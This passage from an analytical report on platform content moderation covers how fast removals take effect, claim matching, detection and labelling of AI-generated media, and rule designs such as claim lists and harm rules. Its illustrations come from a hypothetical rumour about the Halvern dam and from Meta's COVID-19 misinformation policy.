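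The treatment of reposts probably matters more. The simulated platform removes a message from every feed at once, including feeds that received it through a repost. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each post descended from the original has its own 24 hours. A repost made at hour 23 disappears an hour later in the simulation but survives until hour 47 in their model. The simulation is therefore closer to a platform deleting a video that people have shared with the repost button, while the model is closer to people uploading the video again or writing their own version.

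Finally, the simulated accounts may share too slowly. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara et al., 2026) compared an extended version of the same simulator with real Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median delay between a post and its first repost was about six minutes in the real data and 4.9 hours in the simulator. If the original version is similarly slow, a platform that takes a day to act loses much less of its chance to limit the spread in the simulation than it would on X. The extended version changed several parts of the model, so its timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that the earlier results have this problem.

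Evidence from Facebook is closer to the pessimistic answer. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed more than 2 million posts from 2,551 American news sources in late 2020 and early 2021. They used posts that stayed up to estimate how much engagement removed posts would have attracted. In ordinary times, the median removal came after 21 hours and prevented 21% of predicted engagement. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, repeated the analysis in three languages with more frequent checks and found that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement.

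Both studies are imperfect tests of misinformation rules. Most of the posts removed in the later study were spam, and Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook or the author had deleted a post. They checked only once a day, so they missed many of the fastest removals, which would have prevented the most engagement. Both studies also left out engagement with copies and reposts by other people. Still, both used data from a real platform, and a company that takes about a day to remove a post should expect to prevent roughly a quarter of its engagement rather than 60%.

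Goldstein and colleagues' data also cover a rule change made during a crisis. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook banned praise of it, and on 11 January the company announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal". The next day, older posts began to disappear in larger numbers. The researchers counted 1,416 such removals and estimated that the removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' engagement. Facebook had changed its rules quickly by crisis standards, but the posts had already reached nearly everyone they would reach.

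### When other posts fill the gap

All these estimates assume that when a platform removes something, the rest of the network behaves as before. Verdolotti and colleagues tested that assumption for account bans. On day 186 of a 306-day simulation, they banned the five accounts that a detection method had ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content, meaning links to unreliable news sources. They compared the effect measured this way, with everyone else free to react, to the effect measured by deleting the five accounts' later posts from a run without a ban, as researchers do with historical data.

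The ban achieved less when other users could react. With the most effective detection method, the daily share of low-quality content fell by 0.059, about 21% less than the 0.075 that the retrospective method predicted. With the second most effective detection method, the fall was about 12% less than predicted, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The remaining users had reposted other low-quality sources in place of the missing ones.

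Verdolotti and colleagues did not vary the delay, and removing a single post disturbs a network much less than banning its five worst spreaders. But the Facebook studies and Schneider and Rizoiu's formula also estimate what removal prevents without accounting for what people share instead. Their figures are probably somewhat too high for a narrative with many versions in circulation, because a user who cannot find one version can easily repost another.

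### When the story changes before the rule

The models discussed so far measure time from when someone publishes a post or, for bans, from when the platform acts. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) measured it from when a story begins to spread. They fitted a model to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, then simulated a platform that stops all posts on a story at once. Stopping them after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% after four hours. The benefit was much smaller if the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories.

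Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe their assumptions as generous, because the platform would have to notice the story, check it and act on it within that time. It would also need a rule that already covers the story. None of these models includes the revision lag. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) comes closest, with a framework that allows for delays in review, in enforcement and before the effects appear. It points out that a moderator who acts with a delay has to anticipate what the platform will look like when the action takes effect. People who draft rules have to do the same, but much further ahead.

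A simple example of the author's own, with invented numbers, illustrates what the models leave out. Suppose a new variant of a false story appears every 5 days, each different enough to escape a rule that names a specific claim. Suppose also that the company needs 60 days to change that rule, which is close to the few months YouTube can take to test new guidance. About 60 / 5 = 12 variants will then appear before the new wording takes effect.

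Faster enforcement doesn't help with those 12, because no rule covers them yet. Cutting the time it takes to revise a rule from 60 days to 10 would reduce the number to 2. If the new wording names only the latest variant, it won't cover the next one, and the company will have to revise the rule again.

Real variants arrive at irregular intervals and draw audiences of different sizes. A small fraction of posts attracts most of the engagement, so one of the 12 variants might do nearly all the damage. If that is the first one, even a ten-day revision would come too late to prevent most of it.

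## Finding a new false story and its variants

When version 4 of the Halvern rumour appears at three in the afternoon, no rule mentions it and no fact-checker has examined it. Someone has to notice the story about the gates before anyone can judge it, and much of the total delay probably comes before anyone notices it.

### Where warnings come from

Users are the most numerous source of warnings, but they are often late. On X, users can write corrections, called community notes, for misleading posts. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and videos. The median wait for a first note was 9.1 hours for a genuine video with a false caption and 11.3 hours for an AI-generated one. By then, a typical tweet has already received well over half the attention it will ever get. Pressing a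 report button takes less effort than writing a note, so the first reports may arrive sooner. But a platform cannot treat a burst of reports as proof that a post is misleading, because some users report posts to silence people, as *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) points out.

Trusted flaggers are organisations that a national regulator in the EU has accredited as experts in identifying illegal content. Platforms must handle their notices before those of ordinary users. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven of these organisations. One had spent six to seven months and more than 200 working hours getting accredited. The flaggers had a growing workload but no additional resources.

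Platforms can take days to act even on reports that get priority. In its first nine months as a trusted flagger, the Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org sent Meta 1,468 reports, according to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026). Meta acted on 1,465 of them, after 75.4 hours on average, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 to 332.8 hours. In one scheme that impersonated Interpol and Europol, individual advertisements often ran for only 6 to 15 hours. An average response would have come after such an advertisement had ended, although removing the page behind it could still prevent the next one.

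Most of Debunk.org's reports concerned scams, illegal gambling and banned medical products. The legal priority covers only illegal content, so it would not help with a lawful rumour about a dam. Voluntary schemes partly fill this gap. A study for the European Commission found 47 of them, 31 run by platforms (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Some cover elections or civic discourse, and Meta and YouTube accept organisations with expertise in any policy area into their schemes.

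Fact-checkers can spot a campaign when a user would see only one odd video. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es identified 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests that never happened, according to EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations. The people running the accounts wanted enough engagement to qualify for payments from TikTok.

A platform can also watch for posts whose audience is growing. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system that examines a post once it passes 500 views, which still means millions of posts a day. But growth shows only that a post is popular, and the news about the Halvern dam would have spread just as fast if the dam really had broken.

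Account behaviour can give a warning before anyone understands the story. Debunk.org found networks by looking for pages that promoted the same fraudulent websites. Another EFCSN member, Funky Citizens, found hundreds of bot-like accounts posting identical messages. Meta added up its detector's results for each creator and demoted those who posted AI content excessively, though only in the feeds of new and occasional users. It exempted creators with high engagement, so some of the accounts with the largest audiences for AI content were not demoted. Behavioural signals also miss a real Halvern resident who invents the story about the gates and posts it once.

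### Matching posts to checked claims

After a fact-checker has examined a claim, software can search for other posts that make it, a process called claim matching. A language model turns the checked claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each new post. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software scores how similar each post's list is to the claim's, and a post counts as a match if its score is above a threshold the platform chooses.

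Suppose a fact-checker has rejected the claim "The Halvern dam has broken", and seven new posts receive these invented scores:

| New post | Similarity | Repeats the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Halvern dam has burst, share this now" | 0.93 | Yes |
| "The Halvern dam has not broken" (the water authority) | 0.88 | No |
| The original claim in Portuguese | 0.84 | Yes |
| "dams gone at halvern get ur kids out" | 0.76 | Yes |
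| "Has the Halvern dam really broken?" | 0.74 | No |
| "The first Halvern dam broke in 1911" | 0.71 | No |
| "They opened the gates in secret last night" | 0.58 | No, this is version 4 |

Lowering the threshold catches more variants, but also more innocent posts:

| Threshold | Variants caught | Innocent posts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

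No threshold in this example catches the Portuguese version without also catching the water authority's denial. In one sense the denial is a correct match, because the same fact-check applies to both posts. A match shows only that a fact-check is relevant to a post, so the platform still has to work out whether the post asserts, denies or asks about the claim. If the platform removed every match automatically, it would delete the denial along with the rumour.

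A threshold of 0.55 would catch version 4 but link it to a fact-check about whether the dam is intact, which doesn't address the accusation about the gates. Claim matching can find variants of a story only after someone has fact-checked that story.

### Tests on reworded and translated claims

Large systems usually match posts to fact-checks in two stages. A fast model picks out perhaps the 50 closest fact-checks, then a slower one, called a reranker, compares each with the post and reorders them by relevance. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when people edit a claim as they pass it on. They had the language model GPT-4o make realistic edits to tweets, then measured how near the top of the results the right fact-check appeared. A score of 1 means the relevant fact-checks always come first.

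These are the first-stage scores for a small, widely used model. For the last column, GPT-4o rewrote each edited claim in a standard form before the search.

| Edit | Before the edit | After the edit | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and slang | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Negation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Replaced names | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Standardising recovers nearly all of the loss, but it means running a large language model on every post.

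AI-written variants were easier to match than many human ones. When one of the strongest models searched full fact-check articles, AI rewrites lowered its score by less than 3 points out of 100, while replacing every name in the claim lowered it by 13. Magomere and colleagues think an AI rewrite helps the search in the same way as standardising does. The results are reassuring about operators who use AI to produce hundreds of rewordings, but less so about name changes, such as the one that moved a false quotation from Bill Gates to Elon Musk. However, the test covered natural edits, not rewrites designed to defeat the matching system.

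Unfamiliar material caused a larger drop. On 721 claims from a different period and platform, the small model scored 0.53 and the strong model scored 0.64, down from about 0.97 on the original tweets. A new false story is likely to be unfamiliar in the same way.

The best evidence on translated claims comes from a contest that Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. Teams built systems to search up to 272,447 fact-checked claims for ones that matched a post. The best system placed a correct match among its top ten results for 96% of posts when the post and claim were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. In *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025) got their best results by using a large language model to rerank the retrieved claims.

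These percentages are probably higher than a platform would achieve. Even when the right claim is in the top ten, someone still has to pick it out. Every post in the contest had a matching fact-check, so the results do not measure how often a system would wrongly match a post about something nobody has checked. In the main collection behind the contest, about 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks depended on an image or video, which a text search cannot use.

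### Recognising AI-generated media

Version 3, the invented newsreader, has little text to match. A platform can try to recognise such a clip from provenance data, which the AI tool adds to the file, or with a statistical detector, which looks for traces of AI in the picture itself.

One form of provenance data is Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA for attaching a record to a file of how it was made or edited. Another is an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which is a pattern in the image or video itself that software can read. Both can identify AI content reliably if they are still intact and the platform checks for them.

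Uploading a file often removes the attached record of its origin. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted 17 files from ten AI tools on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded the copies they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the file. Someone who saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore unintentionally share it without a readable record of its origin.

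Watermarks last longer, but a platform needs the right tool to read each company's mark. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026) reports 243 tests that journalists ran on the tools AI companies offer the public. Seven providers appeared to have no such tool, and only one of the available tools recognised every test image from its own company. Some generators add no mark, so a missing mark does not show that a video is genuine.

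Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the AI company, but they make many more mistakes. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six of them, without extra training, on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half genuine pictures with misleading captions. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model, recognised 55% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. Gemma 3 recognised 70% but wrongly flagged 31%.

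The false alarms matter more when most images are genuine. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are AI-generated. At GPT-5-mini's rates, the platform would correctly flag 550 of the AI-generated images and wrongly flag about 1,355 of the 9,000 genuine ones. Only 29% of the flagged images would be AI-generated, compared with 79% in the evenly split test.

Detectors also go out of date. RINE, a specialised detector, recognised 75% of AI images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025. Newer detectors would presumably do better on the late 2025 images, but become less accurate when image generators change again.

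Ordinary processing makes detection even harder. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) explains that when platforms compress and resize files to save storage and bandwidth, they damage the traces that detectors rely on. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a benchmark of face-swapped and animated videos, detectors' performance on whole videos fell by an average of 2.2% under moderate compression and 7.5% under strong compression. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found that certain models classified all compressed images as fake, which would include genuine photographs. Repeated uploads and downloads add an unknown amount of compression, and in *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) several existing detectors gave unstable results under these conditions. Editing can also leave only part of a video AI-generated, as in the longer compilations where Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake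 segments.

Meta tries to keep its detector current by continually collecting new posts and retraining it. Yang and colleagues report that, in a test, 89% of the posts it flagged were AI-generated and it found 85% of all the AI-generated posts. These figures look far better than those from X, but Meta built its test differently. Meta mostly counted a post as AI-generated if the text or comments mentioned AI, or if an earlier model had suggested an AI-related keyword, and counted the rest as genuine. A fake that fooled everyone could therefore count as genuine, so the 85% is weak evidence of how well the detector finds the most convincing fakes.

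### How often platforms label AI posts

Auditors can avoid that problem by making the AI content themselves, posting it and checking whether it gets a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, did this in October 2025 and repeated the test in March 2026, as it reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 and checked for labels after 24 hours.

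| Audit | Test posts | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, posted on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 36 (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 |

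Labelling seems to be improving, but the audits used different AI tools, and the last one was small. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may partly reflect the different tools. Results also vary with the file. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, noted that YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content in the March audit. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

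Missing provenance data explains few of the September failures, because 15 of the 17 files carried detectable signals when the researchers uploaded them. The files were also easy cases because they came straight from the generator and nobody had tried to hide their origin.

Labelling was less common on posts already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the results by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had the platform's AI label, including labels that creators had added. Deepfakes in their wider sample had a median of 160,000 views, where figures were available.

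The 33% is a rough estimate. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes, which platforms may also find harder to label. But they could examine only posts that were still online, so the figure doesn't count deepfakes that platforms had already caught and removed.

### AI-made and misleading

Even a perfect AI detector would miss most misleading pictures. Of the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, 60% were genuine pictures with false captions, 23% were edited and 16% were AI-generated. Of the videos, 13% were AI-generated. Version 1 in Halvern, an old video of a real flood, would correctly pass any check for AI generation.

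AI content is often harmless. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 177 of 500 posts to be at least partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 of those to be deepfakes. Many of the others were illustrations or scenes that nobody would mistake for a real event. If the Halvern water authority published an AI animation of how the dam's gates work, a detector could flag the animation just as it flags the false newsreader.

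Recognising AI content is still useful because a realistic AI video of a supposed news event is a good candidate for urgent review. The AI video of missile damage in Haifa in June 2025 reached 700,000 views without a label, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS. A detector could have shown that the footage was artificial, but checking whether missiles had caused such damage in Haifa would have required evidence from the city. WITNESS also reports that people have dismissed real footage of civilian casualties as fabricated, and a false alarm from a detector would give them another reason to do so.

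## Choosing what a rule should target

Once a company has noticed the story about the gates in Halvern, it can act only if one of its rules covers the story. That depends on what the people who drafted the rules chose to target. There are four common designs, and most large platforms use several of them:

- **A claim list** names false statements that users may not post, such as "vaccines cause autism".
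- **A harm rule** names a consequence, such as physical injury, and covers any false claim likely to contribute to it.
- **A behaviour rule** covers the way people post, for example through networks of fake accounts, whether or not their posts are true.
- **An AI-origin rule** covers images, video or audio because someone made them with AI.

A claim list can be out of date within hours, when the story moves to a new claim. An AI-origin rule lasts until people start using a tool or format that its wording doesn't cover. Harm rules and behaviour rules can keep the same wording for years, but someone has to judge each new case.

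### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished precise rules from broad standards by when someone works out what the law forbids. Lawmakers do that work in advance when they write a precise rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, but leave it for a judge to do afterwards when they write a broad standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A precise rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it or figure out how to obey it, so precise rules work better for situations that come up often in much the same form.

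To apply this to a platform with invented numbers, suppose a new entry on a claim list takes 200 hours to research and draft, after which a reviewer needs 10 seconds per post. A broad standard takes 20 hours to write, but a reviewer then needs five minutes per post. The list entry takes 180 hours more at the start and saves 290 seconds per post, so it saves time overall only after about 2,200 posts. If people drop the claim for a new variant after 500 posts, the company has wasted most of the extra work. The case for precise rules is therefore weaker when variants are easy to produce, and it would also be weaker if language models could apply a broad standard quickly.

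Facebook began with something close to a broad standard. In *The New Governors*, Kate Klonick (2018) describes early instructions of about a page that told reviewers to delete a few obvious things, such as nudity, and anything else that made them feel bad. According to Klonick, Facebook moved to detailed rules because it had more users and posts, had spread across countries with different norms, and relied on reviewers from many backgrounds. Thousands of reviewers around the world will not agree on what feels bad the way a dozen colleagues in one office might. Precise rules made their decisions more consistent but were harder to adapt to anything the drafters had not foreseen.

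Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that it is a mistake to judge moderation one post at a time, as a court judges cases. A platform makes millions of decisions, and its earlier choices about software, staff and rules largely determine which mistakes it makes. On this view, the important difference between the designs is their pattern of errors. Reviewers who apply a broad standard make scattered mistakes, some too strict and some too lenient. An outdated entry on a claim list produces the same mistake on every matching post until someone removes the entry.

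### Meta's list of COVID-19 claims

The pandemic was the largest test of a claim list. Meta began removing false claims about COVID-19 in January 2020, and its list grew to about 80 entries, according to the Oversight Board's April 2023 advisory opinion, *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. Between March 2020 and July 2022, the company removed 27 million posts under the policy. It restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, though it lacked the capacity to review every appeal.

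Meta's list of claims to remove turned a harm rule into precise instructions. Under the rule, Meta removed a claim during a public health emergency if health authorities judged it false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Meta's staff watched for claims that were spreading and asked bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) to judge them. Reviewers could then apply those judgements without medical knowledge.

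An entry on a list of banned claims can leave out important context. When Meta asked a health authority whether COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, the authority replied that there was no evidence they do and that unfounded fear of this could lead people to refuse vaccination. But it also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in young men and boys. A reviewer enforcing a ban on the heart attack claim would have to leave up accurate posts about myocarditis, which might use nearly the same words as the banned claim.

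Meta tried to protect legitimate discussion with exceptions for jokes, political opinions, questions and some personal stories. It also worded some entries much more narrowly than others. One covered the claim that social distancing orders were "really just a way to install 5G" wireless equipment, so a variant that replaced 5G with another secret purpose would have escaped it. Another covered any claim that distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus. The broader wording is harder to evade, but it comes closer to banning an argument about how well a public policy works.

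The best-known failure concerned the origin of the virus. Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list on 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post the company kept updating. It dropped the entry on 26 May, 107 days later, citing ongoing investigations. *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (Reuters, 2021) reported that the change came as President Biden announced he had ordered aides to look into the question.

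Nobody proved during those 107 days that the virus was man-made, but the question was still open. The entry wrongly treated it as settled, and that mistake was applied to every matching post. The claim was also only weakly connected to imminent physical harm. One submission to the Board pointed out that people had scapegoated Asian Americans over the virus, which is a real danger, but a less direct one than telling people to drink bleach.

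Meta also had to amend an entry about the disease's death rate, but it did not routinely check whether its entries were still right. Clegg (2022), in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*, asked whether the company should switch to milder measures such as labels. In its review, the Board found that Meta had not asked the health authorities to reassess the 80 claims. It recommended regular reviews, perhaps every three or six months, and a public record of changes to the list.

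The WHO ended the global emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its opinion. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that it would not review the claims one by one, because the emergency that justified the list was over. It would enforce the policy only in countries that still considered COVID-19 an emergency, and only when someone brought a violation to its attention. It did agree to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence available when it last evaluated the policy. That definition is sensible, but it helps users only if the company evaluates the policy often.

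### Whether the removals worked

A list that contains mistakes could still be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the attention that false claims get. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues tested this in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), using 216 public Facebook pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They took a year of posts up to 15 November 2020, just before Facebook began a series of removals, and projected what would have happened without the removals. They compared this projection with what people posted until the end of February 2022.

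| Pages and groups | Posts, compared with the projection | Likes, shares, comments and other reactions, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 51% lower | 27% lower (plausible range: 72% lower to 90% higher) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 68% lower | 33% higher (5% to 69% higher) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 28% lower | 22% lower (12% to 31% lower) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 15% higher (8% lower to 45% higher) | 9% higher (3% lower to 23% higher) |

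Anti-vaccine posts became much rarer, but the study found no clear fall in total engagement with them. Broniatowski and colleagues think the removals moved demand to the pages and groups that remained. Links to less strictly moderated sites, such as Rumble and Gab, also became about three times as common.

The result doesn't prove that removal failed, though it is often taken that way. The range for anti-vaccine pages is so wide that engagement there could have fallen by more than half. The rise in engagement in anti-vaccine groups was not statistically distinguishable from the change in pro-vaccine groups, of which the sample had only eight. The removals also coincided with the arrival of the vaccines, when interest in their side effects would have grown anyway, so engagement might have been even higher without the removals.

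For designing rules, it is more useful to know what people posted instead. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines rose by 41% relative to the earlier trend, and the odds that it promoted alternative medicine rose by 32%. Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that page owners had especially promoted content that "outpaced updates to Facebook’s moderation policies". Many people wanted to know about the risks of a new vaccine before anyone had checked the specific claims about it. Meta's exception for personal stories may also have protected some of these posts.

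Twitter's removals of vaccine misinformation had similarly disappointing results. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets than the earlier trend predicted. But the share from all vaccine-sceptical communities rose from roughly 25% before the policies to roughly 60% by the end of 2022. Some of that rise could be because other people lost interest in discussing vaccines. The study avoids causal language, partly because Twitter also banned 70,000 accounts soon after the removals began, following the attack on the US Capitol.

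### What harm and behaviour rules leave out

A harm rule can cover a claim that nobody foresaw, but it depends on somebody judging the claim in time. Meta reasoned that the fake video of missile damage in Haifa broke no rule because none of its outside partners had flagged it. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Oversight Board agreed that the video was unlikely to cause imminent physical harm but criticised Meta's reasoning. The Board argued that Meta should be able to assess harm itself, especially as many partners said the company had become less responsive to them.

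Which harm a rule targets also matters. Some Board members objected that "imminent physical harm" leaves out slower damage, such as making it harder for people in a war to find reliable information. A rule against "harm to society" would cover that, but two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a post broke it.

The same false claim about vaccines could also do more damage in one country than in another. In its 2022 request to the Board, Meta noted that 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Yet Meta insisted on a single global policy, because separate policies would confuse users and lead to more mistakes by reviewers who cover several countries. It gave up some of the flexibility of a harm rule for consistency, much as Facebook had done when it first wrote detailed rules.

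Platforms can enforce behaviour rules without judging whether a post is true. An operator with 1,000 fake accounts breaks such a rule whatever story the accounts promote, so the operator has to change the method of distribution, which usually takes more work than changing the story. Meta (2026) reports that it has removed 200 networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" since 2017, though nobody knows how many it missed.

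Some operators change how they work. Broniatowski and colleagues searched Facebook for anti-vaccine pages and groups that repeatedly posted the same links within 33 seconds of one another. The odds of this coordinated posting fell to 41% of the earlier trend, but new groups joined in and reconnected parts of the network that the removals had separated. Operators can also recruit real people, as the sham research centre in Latin America did.

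A company can also be slow to enforce a behaviour rule. Meta disabled three accounts behind the page that posted the Haifa video, but only after the Board asked about them.

### Whether AI content needs its own rules

*Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) argues that platforms should enforce the same rules regardless of how content was made. Suppose a post says that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day. If readers don't know where the sentence came from, it is equally dangerous whether a person invented it or copied it from a chatbot, so a policy that treats the two cases differently is arbitrary.

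Fisher and colleagues also argue that special AI rules tend to be too narrow. Meta's former rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying words they had not said, so it left out fake audio and videos of people doing things they had not done. Miguel found that platforms' AI policies often overlooked text as well. A company could keep adding formats and harms to its AI rules, but it would end up duplicating its entire rulebook, so Fisher and colleagues would rather improve the existing rules.

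The Oversight Board wants Meta to create a separate "Community Standard" (Meta's term for a chapter of its published rules, unrelated to Kaplow's broad standards) for AI-generated content. It would explain how Meta preserves provenance data, when it labels AI content, what users must disclose and what happens if they don't. Much of this is now in the misinformation policy, although plenty of AI content deceives nobody. The Board thinks that mixing rules on AI content with rules on misinformation confuses users.

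The two sides agree more than they first appear to. The Board does not want Meta to remove posts merely because AI made them, and says that misleading people is not enough to justify restricting speech. Fisher and colleagues support labels because people have an interest in knowing where a video came from. The two sides disagree about how much a platform should rely on knowing a post's origin.

Critics' best argument against relying on AI labels is that people who want to deceive will not disclose that they used AI, and can choose tools that leave no watermark. When the Oversight Board examined the Haifa video, Meta could automatically label only still images. It labeled a video if the uploader admitted using AI or if a specialist team happened to review it. Labels also do little about some harms, since a hateful image can still degrade people who know that AI made it.

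The Board's best reply is that judging each post by its own harm misses the combined effect of many fakes. A single fake video of a damaged city may injure no one, but many unlabelled fakes give people a reason to doubt genuine footage, including evidence of war crimes. The Haifa video would get no response under a rule that considers only imminent physical harm. Fisher and colleagues could answer that a platform should then label misleading videos of every kind, including old footage with a false caption. That would address more of the problem, but staff would have to establish that each video was misleading, whereas a watermark can identify AI content without that step.

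Fisher and colleagues have the stronger case on removal, because an AI-origin rule would add little to a good harm rule except arbitrary distinctions. But the Board is more persuasive about disclosure, since accurate information about a video's source is useful even when the video is harmless. Meta has moved in a similar direction. Čejková's *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* describes how the company gradually stopped mentioning removing AI-generated misinformation and promoted labels instead. Meta declined to write the separate chapter, however, and the Oversight Board called that a missed opportunity in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026).

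### Halvern under four designs

The Halvern rumour shows how the designs differ in practice. Suppose that real residents post versions 1 and 4, and that one operator uses 40 fake accounts to post versions 2, 3 and 5. Experts agree that false news of a broken dam could cause fatal crashes as people flee. The platform has these four rules:

- **Claim list:** Users may not claim that the Halvern dam has broken.
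- **Harm rule:** Users may not post false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical injury.
- **Behaviour rule:** Users may not run networks of fake accounts.
- **AI-origin rule:** Realistic AI-generated video must carry a label.

The table assumes that the platform finds every post and recognises AI content, so the misses come from the rules themselves.

| Post | Claim list | Harm rule | Behaviour rule | AI-origin rule |
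|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old flood video: "The dam has broken" | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| 2. Same video, captions in other languages | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| 3. AI newsreader announces the break | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| 4. "They opened the gates in secret" | Misses | Misses until someone checks the gates | Misses | Misses |
| 5. "Why will nobody answer a simple question?" | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses |
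| Innocent post it might wrongly catch | A true report, if the dam breaks next winter and the entry is still on the list | A resident's honest warning about a flooded street that reviewers cannot confirm | Sixty neighbours pasting the same notice of a public meeting | The water authority's realistic AI animation of the gates |

The claim list and the harm rule catch the same three versions, but at different times. At eight in the morning the harm rule is already in force, while the list has no entry about Halvern. Once somebody adds the entry, reviewers can deal with thousands of copies quickly and consistently. The AI-origin rule catches only version 3, which the other rules also cover. It also wrongly catches the water authority's animation, but this does less damage than the other rules' wrongful catches because the label would be accurate, even if it made some viewers suspicious.

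Only the behaviour rule catches version 5, and no one has to decide whether the question is legitimate. Residents can still ask it from their own accounts. But if residents, rather than the operator, had posted all five versions, the behaviour rule would have caught none of them.

A platform can combine these strengths by publishing a harm rule, keeping a claim list beneath it as guidance for reviewers, and enforcing the behaviour rule separately. Meta's COVID-19 policy paired a harm rule with a list, but the entries had no expiry date. If each entry lapsed after a fixed period, for example 30 days, unless somebody renewed it, the company would have to recheck the evidence regularly. The entry about the origin of the virus would have come up for review three times before Facebook dropped it.

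Even this combination would miss version 4 at three in the afternoon. The platform could extend the harm rule to rumours that nobody can yet verify, as Meta's does, but it would risk removing more of residents' honest warnings. It would also still need an expert to judge that the story about the gates could get someone hurt, for example if angry residents confronted the staff there. Finding out what happened at the gates would still take time, however well the rule was drafted.

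## Revising a rule in ordinary times and in emergencies

At three in the afternoon, the company in the Halvern example could draft a ban on the gates story in a few minutes, but getting thousands of reviewers and several detection models to apply it correctly would take much longer. Some of that time would go into work that prevents mistakes, and some would be spent waiting.

### The steps of a revision

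A change to a published rule usually goes through six steps, although the order varies and companies seldom publish how long each one takes.

| Step | What happens | What the time buys |
|---|---|---|
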